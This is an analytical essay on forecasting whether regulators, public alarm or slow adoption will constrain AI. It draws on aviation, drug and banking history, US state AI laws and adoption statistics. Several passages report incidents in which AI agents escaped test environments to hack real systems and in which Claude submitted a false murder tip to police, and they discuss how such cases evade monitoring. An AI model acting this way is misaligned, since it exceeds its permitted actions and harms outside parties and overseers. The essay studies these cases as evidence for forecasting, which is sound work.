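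On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault. In December its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash.

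Delegation helps explain why the FAA missed the flaw at first. But by December it knew about the danger, had estimated the risk, and could have grounded the aircraft at any time. The failure that led to the second crash was therefore at the third link, the use of its authority. The FAA's reasoning wasn't absurd, since an estimate of 15 crashes over several decades implies a fairly low risk in any one winter. Still, anyone who assumed in December that a regulator would stop a deadly flaw it knew about would have been wrong.

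Bank supervision before 2008 failed at an earlier stage. The US had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression, and many lenders and officials believed it wouldn't have one. In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, then President Bush's chief economic adviser, told CNBC that prices had never fallen nationwide and were more likely to rise more slowly or stabilise. Prices fell by about 27% between 2006 and 2012.

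Supervisors could see that lenders were making risky loans, and they issued guidance on some of these loans in autumn 2006, after house prices had peaked. The Federal Reserve gained the power to ban unfair mortgage lending in 1994 but didn't adopt broad rules until July 2008. Reluctance to regulate was part of the reason, but I think the main failure was in detection, because the belief about house prices made thousands of bad loans look like scattered local problems. Supervisors and banks shared this belief, so supervisors were a poor check on it.

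The best-known case of a regulator preventing harm is thalidomide. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell the drug in the US as a sedative. It was already on sale in West Germany and elsewhere. Under the law of the time, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and sent the application back, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly, and in 1961 asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, German doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. More than 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide, but only about 17 in the US, where Merrell had given tablets to doctors for supposed trials.

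The FDA kept thalidomide off the US market before its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, knew that the drug caused birth defects. Merrell needed the agency's approval to sell it, so an unanswered question was enough to block it. The Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, was already in service, so the FAA had to decide that the danger justified grounding it. A forecaster judging whether a regulator will intervene should therefore ask what happens if the regulator remains unsure.

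### What the AI laws allow

In the US, an AI company can usually release its model. Three states have passed laws on the most powerful models, but none of these laws requires a regulator's approval before release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety framework and audit rules a year later |
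| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The main duties are similar, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. They fall mostly on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and send the state their assessments of risks from models they use internally. California and Illinois also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger.

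Legislators weakened the penalties before the laws took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York lowered its maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $20 billion a year, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

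The companies also write the frameworks they must follow. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes the document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. An auditor who checks whether Anthropic followed it will probably find that the company did.

Supporters of these laws reasonably answer that nobody yet knows what detailed rules to write. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If the supporters are right, the laws could succeed without stopping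 a single model, and a forecaster should count them mainly as help with detection.

The European Union has more authority. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. From August 2026 it allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Most of the act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, were also due to start in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

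There is little enforcement to learn from because the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's SB 53 had its best-known test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

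According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York's similar definition includes loss of control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. Regulators may therefore not hear about the near misses that would give them time to prevent something worse.

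OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An AI safety group has sued OpenAI over the incident, so a court could act even though the regulator did not.

### Who noticed the false police tip

Another incident from the same month shows how detection works in practice. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area".

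ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline:

- The tip went to spam, for reasons the police didn't explain, and never reached homicide investigators.
- Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted the form.
- Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days later. Until then they had not known about it.
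- Anthropic published its report on 9 October.

The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had the tip in their records the whole time, but it looked like any other anonymous message, with no contact details. Only Anthropic had the log showing that an AI had written it. A spam filter prevented the harm, and no one detected the cause.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything "destructive", but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. So a monitor that checked only for broken instructions could easily have missed this.

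The new state laws would not have helped much. Nobody was hurt, so the tip would probably not count as a critical safety incident. Even if it did, a reporting deadline can't make a company find something sooner. A 72-hour limit that started when Anthropic discovered the tip would have shortened the 81-day delay by six days.

Other incidents have taken longer to surface. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts that METR, an outside evaluator, had asked to see. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

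Anthropic deserves some credit for this record, because it searched, published what it found and told those affected. But for a forecaster, the record also means that a quiet period is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose half of all such incidents take more than four months to come to light, and the chance of discovery is the same each month. An incident then has a 71% chance of staying hidden for at least two months. Someone who was 50% sure that an incident had happened two months ago should still be 41% sure after hearing nothing.

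Detection is better for dangerous abilities than for incidents. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 15*, a newsletter on the politics of AI, that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from all five leading American developers with their safeguards reduced or switched off. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Federal officials may therefore know quite early that a model is dangerous. But the center does not license models, so its findings don't by themselves stop a release.

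### Acting, and acting in time

The state agencies that will enforce the new laws are just starting. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration for developers on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). This is reasonable preparation for a law that takes effect in January, but a small new office will find it hard to challenge a company's technical judgement in its first year.

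The federal government has mostly relied on informal pressure. In late September, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an agreement on self-policing that Trump called "morally binding". After Anthropic's report in October, officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). They responded within about a day of the report's publication, but nearly three months after the false tip.

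The fourth link is especially hard to satisfy in AI. Illinois will start requiring audits about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, and the first auditors would be checking models that can do tasks 32 times as long as models could do when the law was signed. A delay that would be normal in aviation or medicine can make an AI rule out of date before it takes effect.

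To see what the four links imply together, take this claim: if a company builds a model in 2027 that could cause serious harm, US officials will get it stopped or delayed in time. I would start with something like these probabilities, each assuming that the earlier links hold:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| Officials learn of the danger before the harm | 60% |
| They have legal authority to stop or delay the model | 20% |
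| They use it | 50% |
| They use it in time | 50% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 3%. Officials might also succeed without legal authority, by persuading the company. If persuasion has a 10% chance of working when the legal route fails, the total probability of success is about 13%. These inputs are rough, and someone who expects more from informal pressure could easily reach 25%.

The table is more useful for judging which news matters. Better testing that raised the probability of the first link from 60% to 90% would raise that of the legal route only from 3% to 4.5%. A federal law that required approval before release would strengthen the last three links, because officials could prevent a release by not approving it, as the FDA did with thalidomide. A forecaster should therefore react much more to a licensing bill becoming law than to another reporting requirement. Even with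 a licensing law, officials could share the companies' mistaken beliefs, as bank supervisors did.

### Public alarm as a separate prior

Some forecasters expect that as AI becomes more powerful, it will frighten people or take their jobs, and that the public will then force politicians to respond. This institutional prior differs from "regulators will catch it" because alarmed voters can give officials authority they don't yet have.

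Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected public alarm too early. Their median forecast for 2025 was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's top problem, but only about 0.6% did. Little had changed by April 2026, when fewer than 1% of respondents in a Fox poll cited by Saunders volunteered anything about AI as their top concern.

By autumn AI was much more prominent. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned in the November midterm elections on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that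 they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will set the agenda from January.

These polls can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because a person can be very concerned about AI when asked about it and still name the cost of living as the country's top problem. So the 73% doesn't show that the forecast of 2% has come true, or that AI decided how people voted. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though such a law would still need Trump's signature.

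The political scientist Andy Hall, whose argument Saunders summarises, distinguishes anxiety from backlash. Hall expects a populist backlash once unemployment has risen by about two percentage points and voters have a clear story that AI is to blame. The estimate comes from past elections, in which a one-point rise in unemployment went with a loss of about one point in the governing party's vote. Hall's claim is a structural prior with a testable trigger. Unemployment had risen by far less than two points by the midterms, so the growth in concern about AI had other causes. Unemployment is therefore not the only thing to watch, though this doesn't refute Hall's claim about backlash.

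### Right in direction, wrong in timing

A forecaster can be right that public alarm will come and still score badly on a question about when. Someone who gave a 70% chance that it would arrive in 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.49 on that question if it arrives in 2026 instead.

The way to avoid this is to forecast the delay as well as the direction. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the mechanism is real, and thinks that if it is, alarm has an even chance of arriving within three years. If the chance is the same each year, then

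$$P(\text{alarm within } t \text{ years})=0.9\times\left(1-2^{-t/3}\right)$$

This gives a probability of 19% within the first year and 33% within the first two. People who feel 90% sure that a mechanism will work often give a probability close to 90% for next year, which would be right only if they expected it to work almost immediately.

The same model can be used to calculate how much a year without alarm should lower the forecaster's confidence in the mechanism. Even if the mechanism was real, there was a 79% chance that alarm would not arrive in the first year, so their confidence should fall only from 90% to 88%. If they had expected alarm within six months, that chance would have been 25%, and their confidence should fall to 69%. The miss in 2025 was therefore good evidence against a fast mechanism but weak evidence against a slow one.

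A constant yearly chance is a simplification, because alarm often follows a particular event, as it did with thalidomide. A bill to tighten US drug law was struggling in Congress when the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a stronger version less than three months later. The alarm led to a law so quickly partly because legislators already had a bill to amend.

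California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). With bills like this already written, lawmakers are more likely to respond quickly to the next serious incident than they were in 2025. A forecaster could estimate the chance of such an incident and the chance that a law would follow within six months, then multiply the two. This estimate is easier to check against events than a general belief that the public will become alarmed.

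### Does extrapolation fail in politics?

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters who did well on AI capabilities shouldn't expect to keep doing as well. They had an advantage, or "alpha", because they took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously when others thought the results sounded like science fiction. But politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI goes. No chart can show how Democrats will think about extinction risk, or whether the US and China will negotiate.

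Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT.

| Claims that held up | Claims that mostly failed |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then reason in written notes, then act as agents | AI causes a big surge in propaganda |
| By 2023, revenue can pay back training runs costing over $100 million | The internet splits into ideological blocs with their own technology |
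| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations | Censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | AI persuasion shifts people's political views |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | |

Nardo finds a similar pattern in *AI 2027*, whose technical forecasts are roughly on track. The scenario had China centralising its AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

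The pattern is striking, but the sample is small and some claims are hard to classify. Revenue is an economic forecast, and what companies let chatbots say about feelings is at least partly cultural, yet both claims held up. Kokotajlo thinks a propaganda surge did happen but was smaller than feared, so that claim was wrong mainly about size. *AI 2027* is also a scenario, so one wrong detail counts for less than a failed forecast that was given a high probability.

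Nardo also notes that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 post, even though a team wrote it and it looks only two years ahead instead of five. Nardo attributes this to politics mattering more now. Alternatively, the later team may have been more careful about stating its uncertainty, which would make its forecasts less precise even if the world had become no harder to predict.

Even if Nardo is right that extrapolation works for capabilities and not for politics, the failed claims are evidence against relying on structural priors for political questions, because they were structural priors themselves. The forecast that the internet would split into ideological blocs came from reasoning about what the technology would let people do, since nobody in 2021 had a trend line for it. The claim about China likewise seems to rest on reasoning about what a government short of computing power would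 want. Both forecasts were plausible, but people and governments didn't act as predicted by the stated date.

A no-change forecast would have done better on all five: no great surge in propaganda, no divided internet, no new bubbles, no mass persuasion and no centralisation in China. The first four are closely related, so it is safer to count them as one win on the information environment, with China as a second, independent win. Laplace's rule then gives the no-change forecast a 75% chance of beating the story next time. But it would have missed AI's rise as a political issue in 2026, and counting that as a third episode lowers the figure to 60%.

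For political questions a year or two ahead, I would therefore start with a weight of 60% to 75% on no change and leave the rest for the structural story. Take the forecast about China, made when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. If the scenario's reasoning implied a 60% chance of centralisation by mid-2026, and no change implied 5%, a 75% weight on no change gives

$$0.75\times 5\%+0.25\times 60\%\approx 19\%$$

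A forecaster who said 19% would have lost little when it didn't happen, and would still have treated it as a real possibility.

Nardo's evidence thus supports wider uncertainty more than it supports structural priors. For a quantity, such as the share of voters who name AI as their top concern, that means a wider range. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who thinks the chance could equally well be 10% or 60% still has to report 35%, but the greater uncertainty means they should revise that number more when evidence arrives. For example, a committee vote or a public statement from Trump should substantially change a forecast of whether Congress will pass a binding AI law in 2027, because the forecast rests on so little other evidence.

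## When the structural prior should keep its weight

The default weight of 25% is for a structural prior whose mechanism the forecaster hasn't tested, and some priors deserve much more. A prior can deserve more weight if it rests on a physical limit that engineers can measure, such as the heat that stopped the rise in processor speeds. It can also deserve more if people are about to respond to the trend, if only a fitted curve supports the trend, or if the event is too rare to show up in the data. AI abilities may also be a poor guide to an outcome that depends on slow-moving organisations adopting AI first.

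### When people respond to the trend

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that in almost a century of British data, wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for US prices and described it as a menu for policymakers, though they warned that it could shift. They roughly estimated that prices would be stable at 5% to 6% unemployment, and that reducing unemployment to 3% would bring inflation of 4% to 5% a year. The curve seemed to hold in the 1960s, when unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 and inflation rose from 1% to more than 5%.

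Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that the relation would break down once governments relied on it. Workers and companies set wages and prices partly according to the inflation they expect, so

$$\pi_t=\pi^e_t-a\,(u_t-u^*)$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation, $\pi^e_t$ is the inflation people expected, $u_t$ is unemployment, $u^*$ is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches expectations, and $a$ is the strength of the effect. While people expect roughly the same inflation every year, the data show a simple trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If a government holds unemployment below $u^*$ for years, people come to expect the higher inflation. Once they expect whatever happened last year, the equation becomes

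$$\pi_t-\pi_{t-1}=a\,(u^*-u_t)$$

and inflation rises every year. Suppose $u^*$ is 5.5%, $a$ is 0.5 and the government holds unemployment at 3.5%. A forecaster who trusts the old curve expects inflation to go up by one point and stay there. After five years it is five points higher.

In 1975 the US had 8.5% unemployment and about 9% inflation, a combination far off the old Phillips curve. The oil shock of 1973 was partly responsible, but unemployment and inflation had already risen together in 1970. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that if people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, a relation measured under one policy may not hold under another. Economists call this general argument the *Lucas critique*.

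Friedman and Phelps were persuasive because, before the data changed, they said who would respond, to what, and which way inflation would then move. Predicting only that someone will surely react doesn't meet that standard. A forecast about AI alters the trend only if it reaches someone who can change the trend and gives them information they weren't already acting on.

The closest AI parallel to the Phillips curve is probably the relation between benchmark scores and usefulness. It holds while developers aren't targeting the benchmark. Once they train their models to score well on it, scores can stay on trend while usefulness falls behind, and Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests that this has happened to some extent. A forecaster can still trust the trend to predict benchmark scores, but should give the prior more weight when predicting usefulness in real work.

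Responses to forecasts of harm can make those forecasts less accurate. In the biosecurity survey, experts estimated that epidemic risk would be about two-thirds lower with safeguards, so a forecast that prompted those safeguards would turn out too high. Forecasts of fast progress can become more accurate, because they attract investors whose money speeds up progress.

The forecaster can check whether this condition applies by estimating the size of the response in the same units as the trend. Anthropic's six-week training delay was a real response, but it reduced growth in time horizon by only about 0.4 of a doubling. A law that required approval before release would be a regime change, because past data on releases come from a period when companies decided for themselves whether to release.

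### When a curve has no mechanism behind it

In spring 2020 the White House cited forecasts of US Covid deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. IHME's first model didn't simulate how people infect one another. It fitted a curve to the deaths so far:

$$D(t)=\frac{p}{2}\Bigl[1+\operatorname{erf}\bigl(\alpha(t-\beta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

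$D(t)$ is total deaths by day $t$, $p$ is the final total, $\beta$ is the day on which daily deaths peak, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply they rise and fall. The error function, erf, gives daily deaths the shape of a bell curve, so they fall exactly as fast as they rose.

| Date of forecast | Predicted US deaths by about the start of August | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,000 | 38,000–162,000 |
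| 8 April | 60,000 | 31,000–127,000 |
| 4 May (new model) | 134,000 | 95,000–243,000 |
| Actual, 4 August | More than 150,000 | |

The US passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April, with three months of the April forecast still to run.

The formula explains the error. On the peak day, when $t=\beta$, the erf term is zero and $D$ is $p/2$, so the model assumes that half of all deaths come before the peak. Daily deaths peaked in mid-April at about 2,200, when the total was around 30,000. Doubling that gives 60,000. (IHME fitted each state separately, so this is only a rough reconstruction.)

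A simple model of infection would have given a different answer. If each infected person infects $R$ others, infections grow at a rate of $\gamma(R-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. With $R=3$ before lockdowns, the growth rate is $2\gamma$. If lockdowns cut $R$ to 0.9, infections fall at a rate of $0.1\gamma$, one-twentieth as fast as they rose. Even if nobody infected anyone else, infections would fall at a rate of only $\gamma$, half as fast as they rose. If daily deaths had fallen by 1% to 2% a day from the April peak, the total would have reached between about 130,000 and 180,000 by 4 August. Daily deaths actually rose again in July, but the total was still in that range.

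The symmetrical curve was itself a structural assumption, so this was not a case of data losing to theory. The US data couldn't test that assumption in early April because deaths had not yet peaked. At first IHME took the shape of the decline from Wuhan, which had a much stricter lockdown. In May it switched to a model that included transmission, and its forecast roughly doubled.

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to time horizons. It depends on the same kind of doubling, because its ceiling is always twice its height at the inflection point. Forecasts from METR's exponential have been more accurate so far, but they also depend on an assumed shape.

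A forecaster can check how much a forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve by fitting two or three curves that match the past about equally well. If they give similar answers for the date in question, the data largely determine the forecast, and the prior can stay at its default weight. If the answers diverge, the forecaster should use evidence about the mechanism to choose between the curves, since the past data fit all of them. For AI, an exponential and a late-peaking S-curve may agree for the next six months and be far apart in three years, so the same prior can deserve little weight in a six-month forecast and a lot in a three-year one.

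### When the event is rare

The record of AI releases contains no catastrophe, so a no-change forecast for the next release is zero. To see how little that record proves, suppose companies have made $n$ releases, each with the same independent chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence makes this equal to 5%:

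$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives the *rule of three*:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty releases without a catastrophe are consistent with a risk of up to about 10% per release (9.5% if calculated exactly). At that level, another 30 releases would almost certainly include a catastrophe.

By Bayes' rule, a record of 30 clean releases does little to change an existing estimate. If a forecaster's prior is equivalent to seeing one catastrophe in $m$ releases, the record lowers the estimate from $1/m$ to $1/(m+30)$.

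| Estimated risk per release before | After 30 clean releases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.77% |
| 0.1% | 0.097% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 10%, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. A likelihood ratio of 20 between those two figures would require about 330 clean releases.

Assuming that every release carries the same risk also makes the record look more reassuring than it is. GPT-2 could not have helped anyone build a weapon. If only the last five models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the record is consistent with a risk of up to 45% for each of them.

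People relied too much on the Space Shuttle's clean record. NASA flew it 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Twenty-four successes were hardly evidence for the lower estimate, because even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there was a 79% chance of no losses in 24 flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%. The engineers' prior was better because it was based on knowledge of the parts.

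For rare catastrophes, the structural prior should keep almost all its weight, whether it is reassuring or alarming. Since forecasters can't use the record to correct either kind of prior, they have to find support elsewhere, for instance by testing each link in the argument.

Near-misses can help with that. Suppose a catastrophe requires a dangerous failure, with probability $q$ per release, and then the failure of every remaining safeguard, with probability $r$:

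$$p=q\times r$$

If six of 30 releases had a near-miss, $q$ is about 20%. Six near-misses without a catastrophe still allow $r$ to be as high as 39%, so $p$ could be about 8%, hardly better than the 9.5% from the clean record alone. Testing the safeguards separately helps much more. If they hold in all 300 tests, the rule of three puts $r$ below about 1% and $p$ below about 0.2%. The lower estimate is valid only if the tests resemble the real failure and whatever causes the failure doesn't also disable the safeguards.

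NASA also had near-misses on several shuttle flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Officials noted that the seals had eroded only a third of the way to failure and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. The officials were treating each near-miss as a successful test of $r$, when it was mainly evidence that $q$ was higher than the design allowed.

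Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police should also raise estimates of $q$, but it is weak evidence about $r$, because a spam filter stopped it and nobody had designed that filter to catch such tips. Forecasters should also compare the number of near-misses with how hard people looked for them, since the count could rise because of better searching.

### When organisations adopt AI slowly

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and use spreads as organisations, laws and habits change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention needn't speed up the last stage. They expect large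 economic effects to take decades.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor didn't save factories much. The gains came when owners rebuilt factories around production lines, and then changed how they trained and organised workers.

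"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. It cites a review of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment, which found that most relied on simple methods that were decades old. One newer tool, which the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Such failures give hospitals good reason to wait before adopting new tools, and regulators often require them to wait.

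#### The figures for late 2026

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports a national survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the survey's earlier results. The 2024 figures are estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

| Measure | August 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | – | 45.2% | 40.5% |
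| Share of all work hours spent using it | 0.5–3.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work time saved | – | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The fall since May may be noise. Over the two years, the share of work hours grew somewhere between 1.5-fold and elevenfold, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in that time. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", because workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

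Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone looks faster, at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but quarterly figures are volatile. The 2.1% of time saved with AI matches the year's growth only by coincidence, because those savings have built up since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, at a little under 0.6 percentage points a year. Even if workers turned all the time saved into extra output, AI would explain only about a quarter of the latest year's growth. The savings are also self-reported, and METR's trial with software developers gives reason to doubt such reports.

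Employment is another case where the structural prior should keep its weight. Todd found no large effect of AI on jobs or GDP by October. Dario Amodei's May 2025 warning of an imminent collapse in white-collar employment has not come true so far.

Company revenue is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A forecast of AI companies' sales based on slow adoption would have been far too low. A few heavy users may account for much of the gap between fast revenue growth and shallow adoption. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 55% of workers didn't use AI regularly, while the 9% who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved.

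Adoption has also been faster than some people expected. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. According to Harvard's tracker, generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach its level of use at work. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of comparison, because computers were expensive and their buyers may have used them for many more hours than people use generative AI.

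For forecasts of employment and economy-wide productivity over the next year or two, a weight of about 75% on the slow-adoption prior seems reasonable. The direct data support this prior. The conflicting evidence is about AI capabilities, which are only a proxy for what employers do.

#### What the figures can't settle

The same data are much weaker evidence against a sudden change later. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until companies had "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper). Both groups expected slow adoption in 2026, so observing it gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their views.

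In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years that would make AI's present-day limits irrelevant. But Narayanan and Kapoor think those limits lie mostly outside the AI, in experiments, institutions and access to real-world feedback, and that improving the AI's design can't remove them.

Their position can look impossible to refute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement from September 2025, calls the thesis "almost tautological" and argues that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. The second point is fair, because they never claimed that progress would stall. But it means that they need to name other evidence that would count, and to some extent they have:

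- In the joint statement they accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.
- The guide acknowledges that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.
- They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, so this prediction still stands, but only just.

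Both groups expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a counterexample, and it came less than a year after the forecast.

Their latest statements give self-improvement a larger role. At a conference in July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first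 tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled comes mostly from checkable tasks, so it doesn't contradict this result. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, confidence in slow adoption should fall, even if employment figures haven't changed.

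#### Which risks it applies to

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter in May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. Their case on misuse rests on other claims, such as that defenders can use the same tools and that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The laboratory trial in which AI didn't help novices gives some support to the claim about biological attacks, but each claim needs its own test.

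It also provides little evidence about risks inside AI companies, which adopt their own models first. AI can also affect organisations that haven't adopted it. For example, Claude filled in a Philadelphia police form even though the police hadn't installed Claude.

### A checklist for keeping a prior

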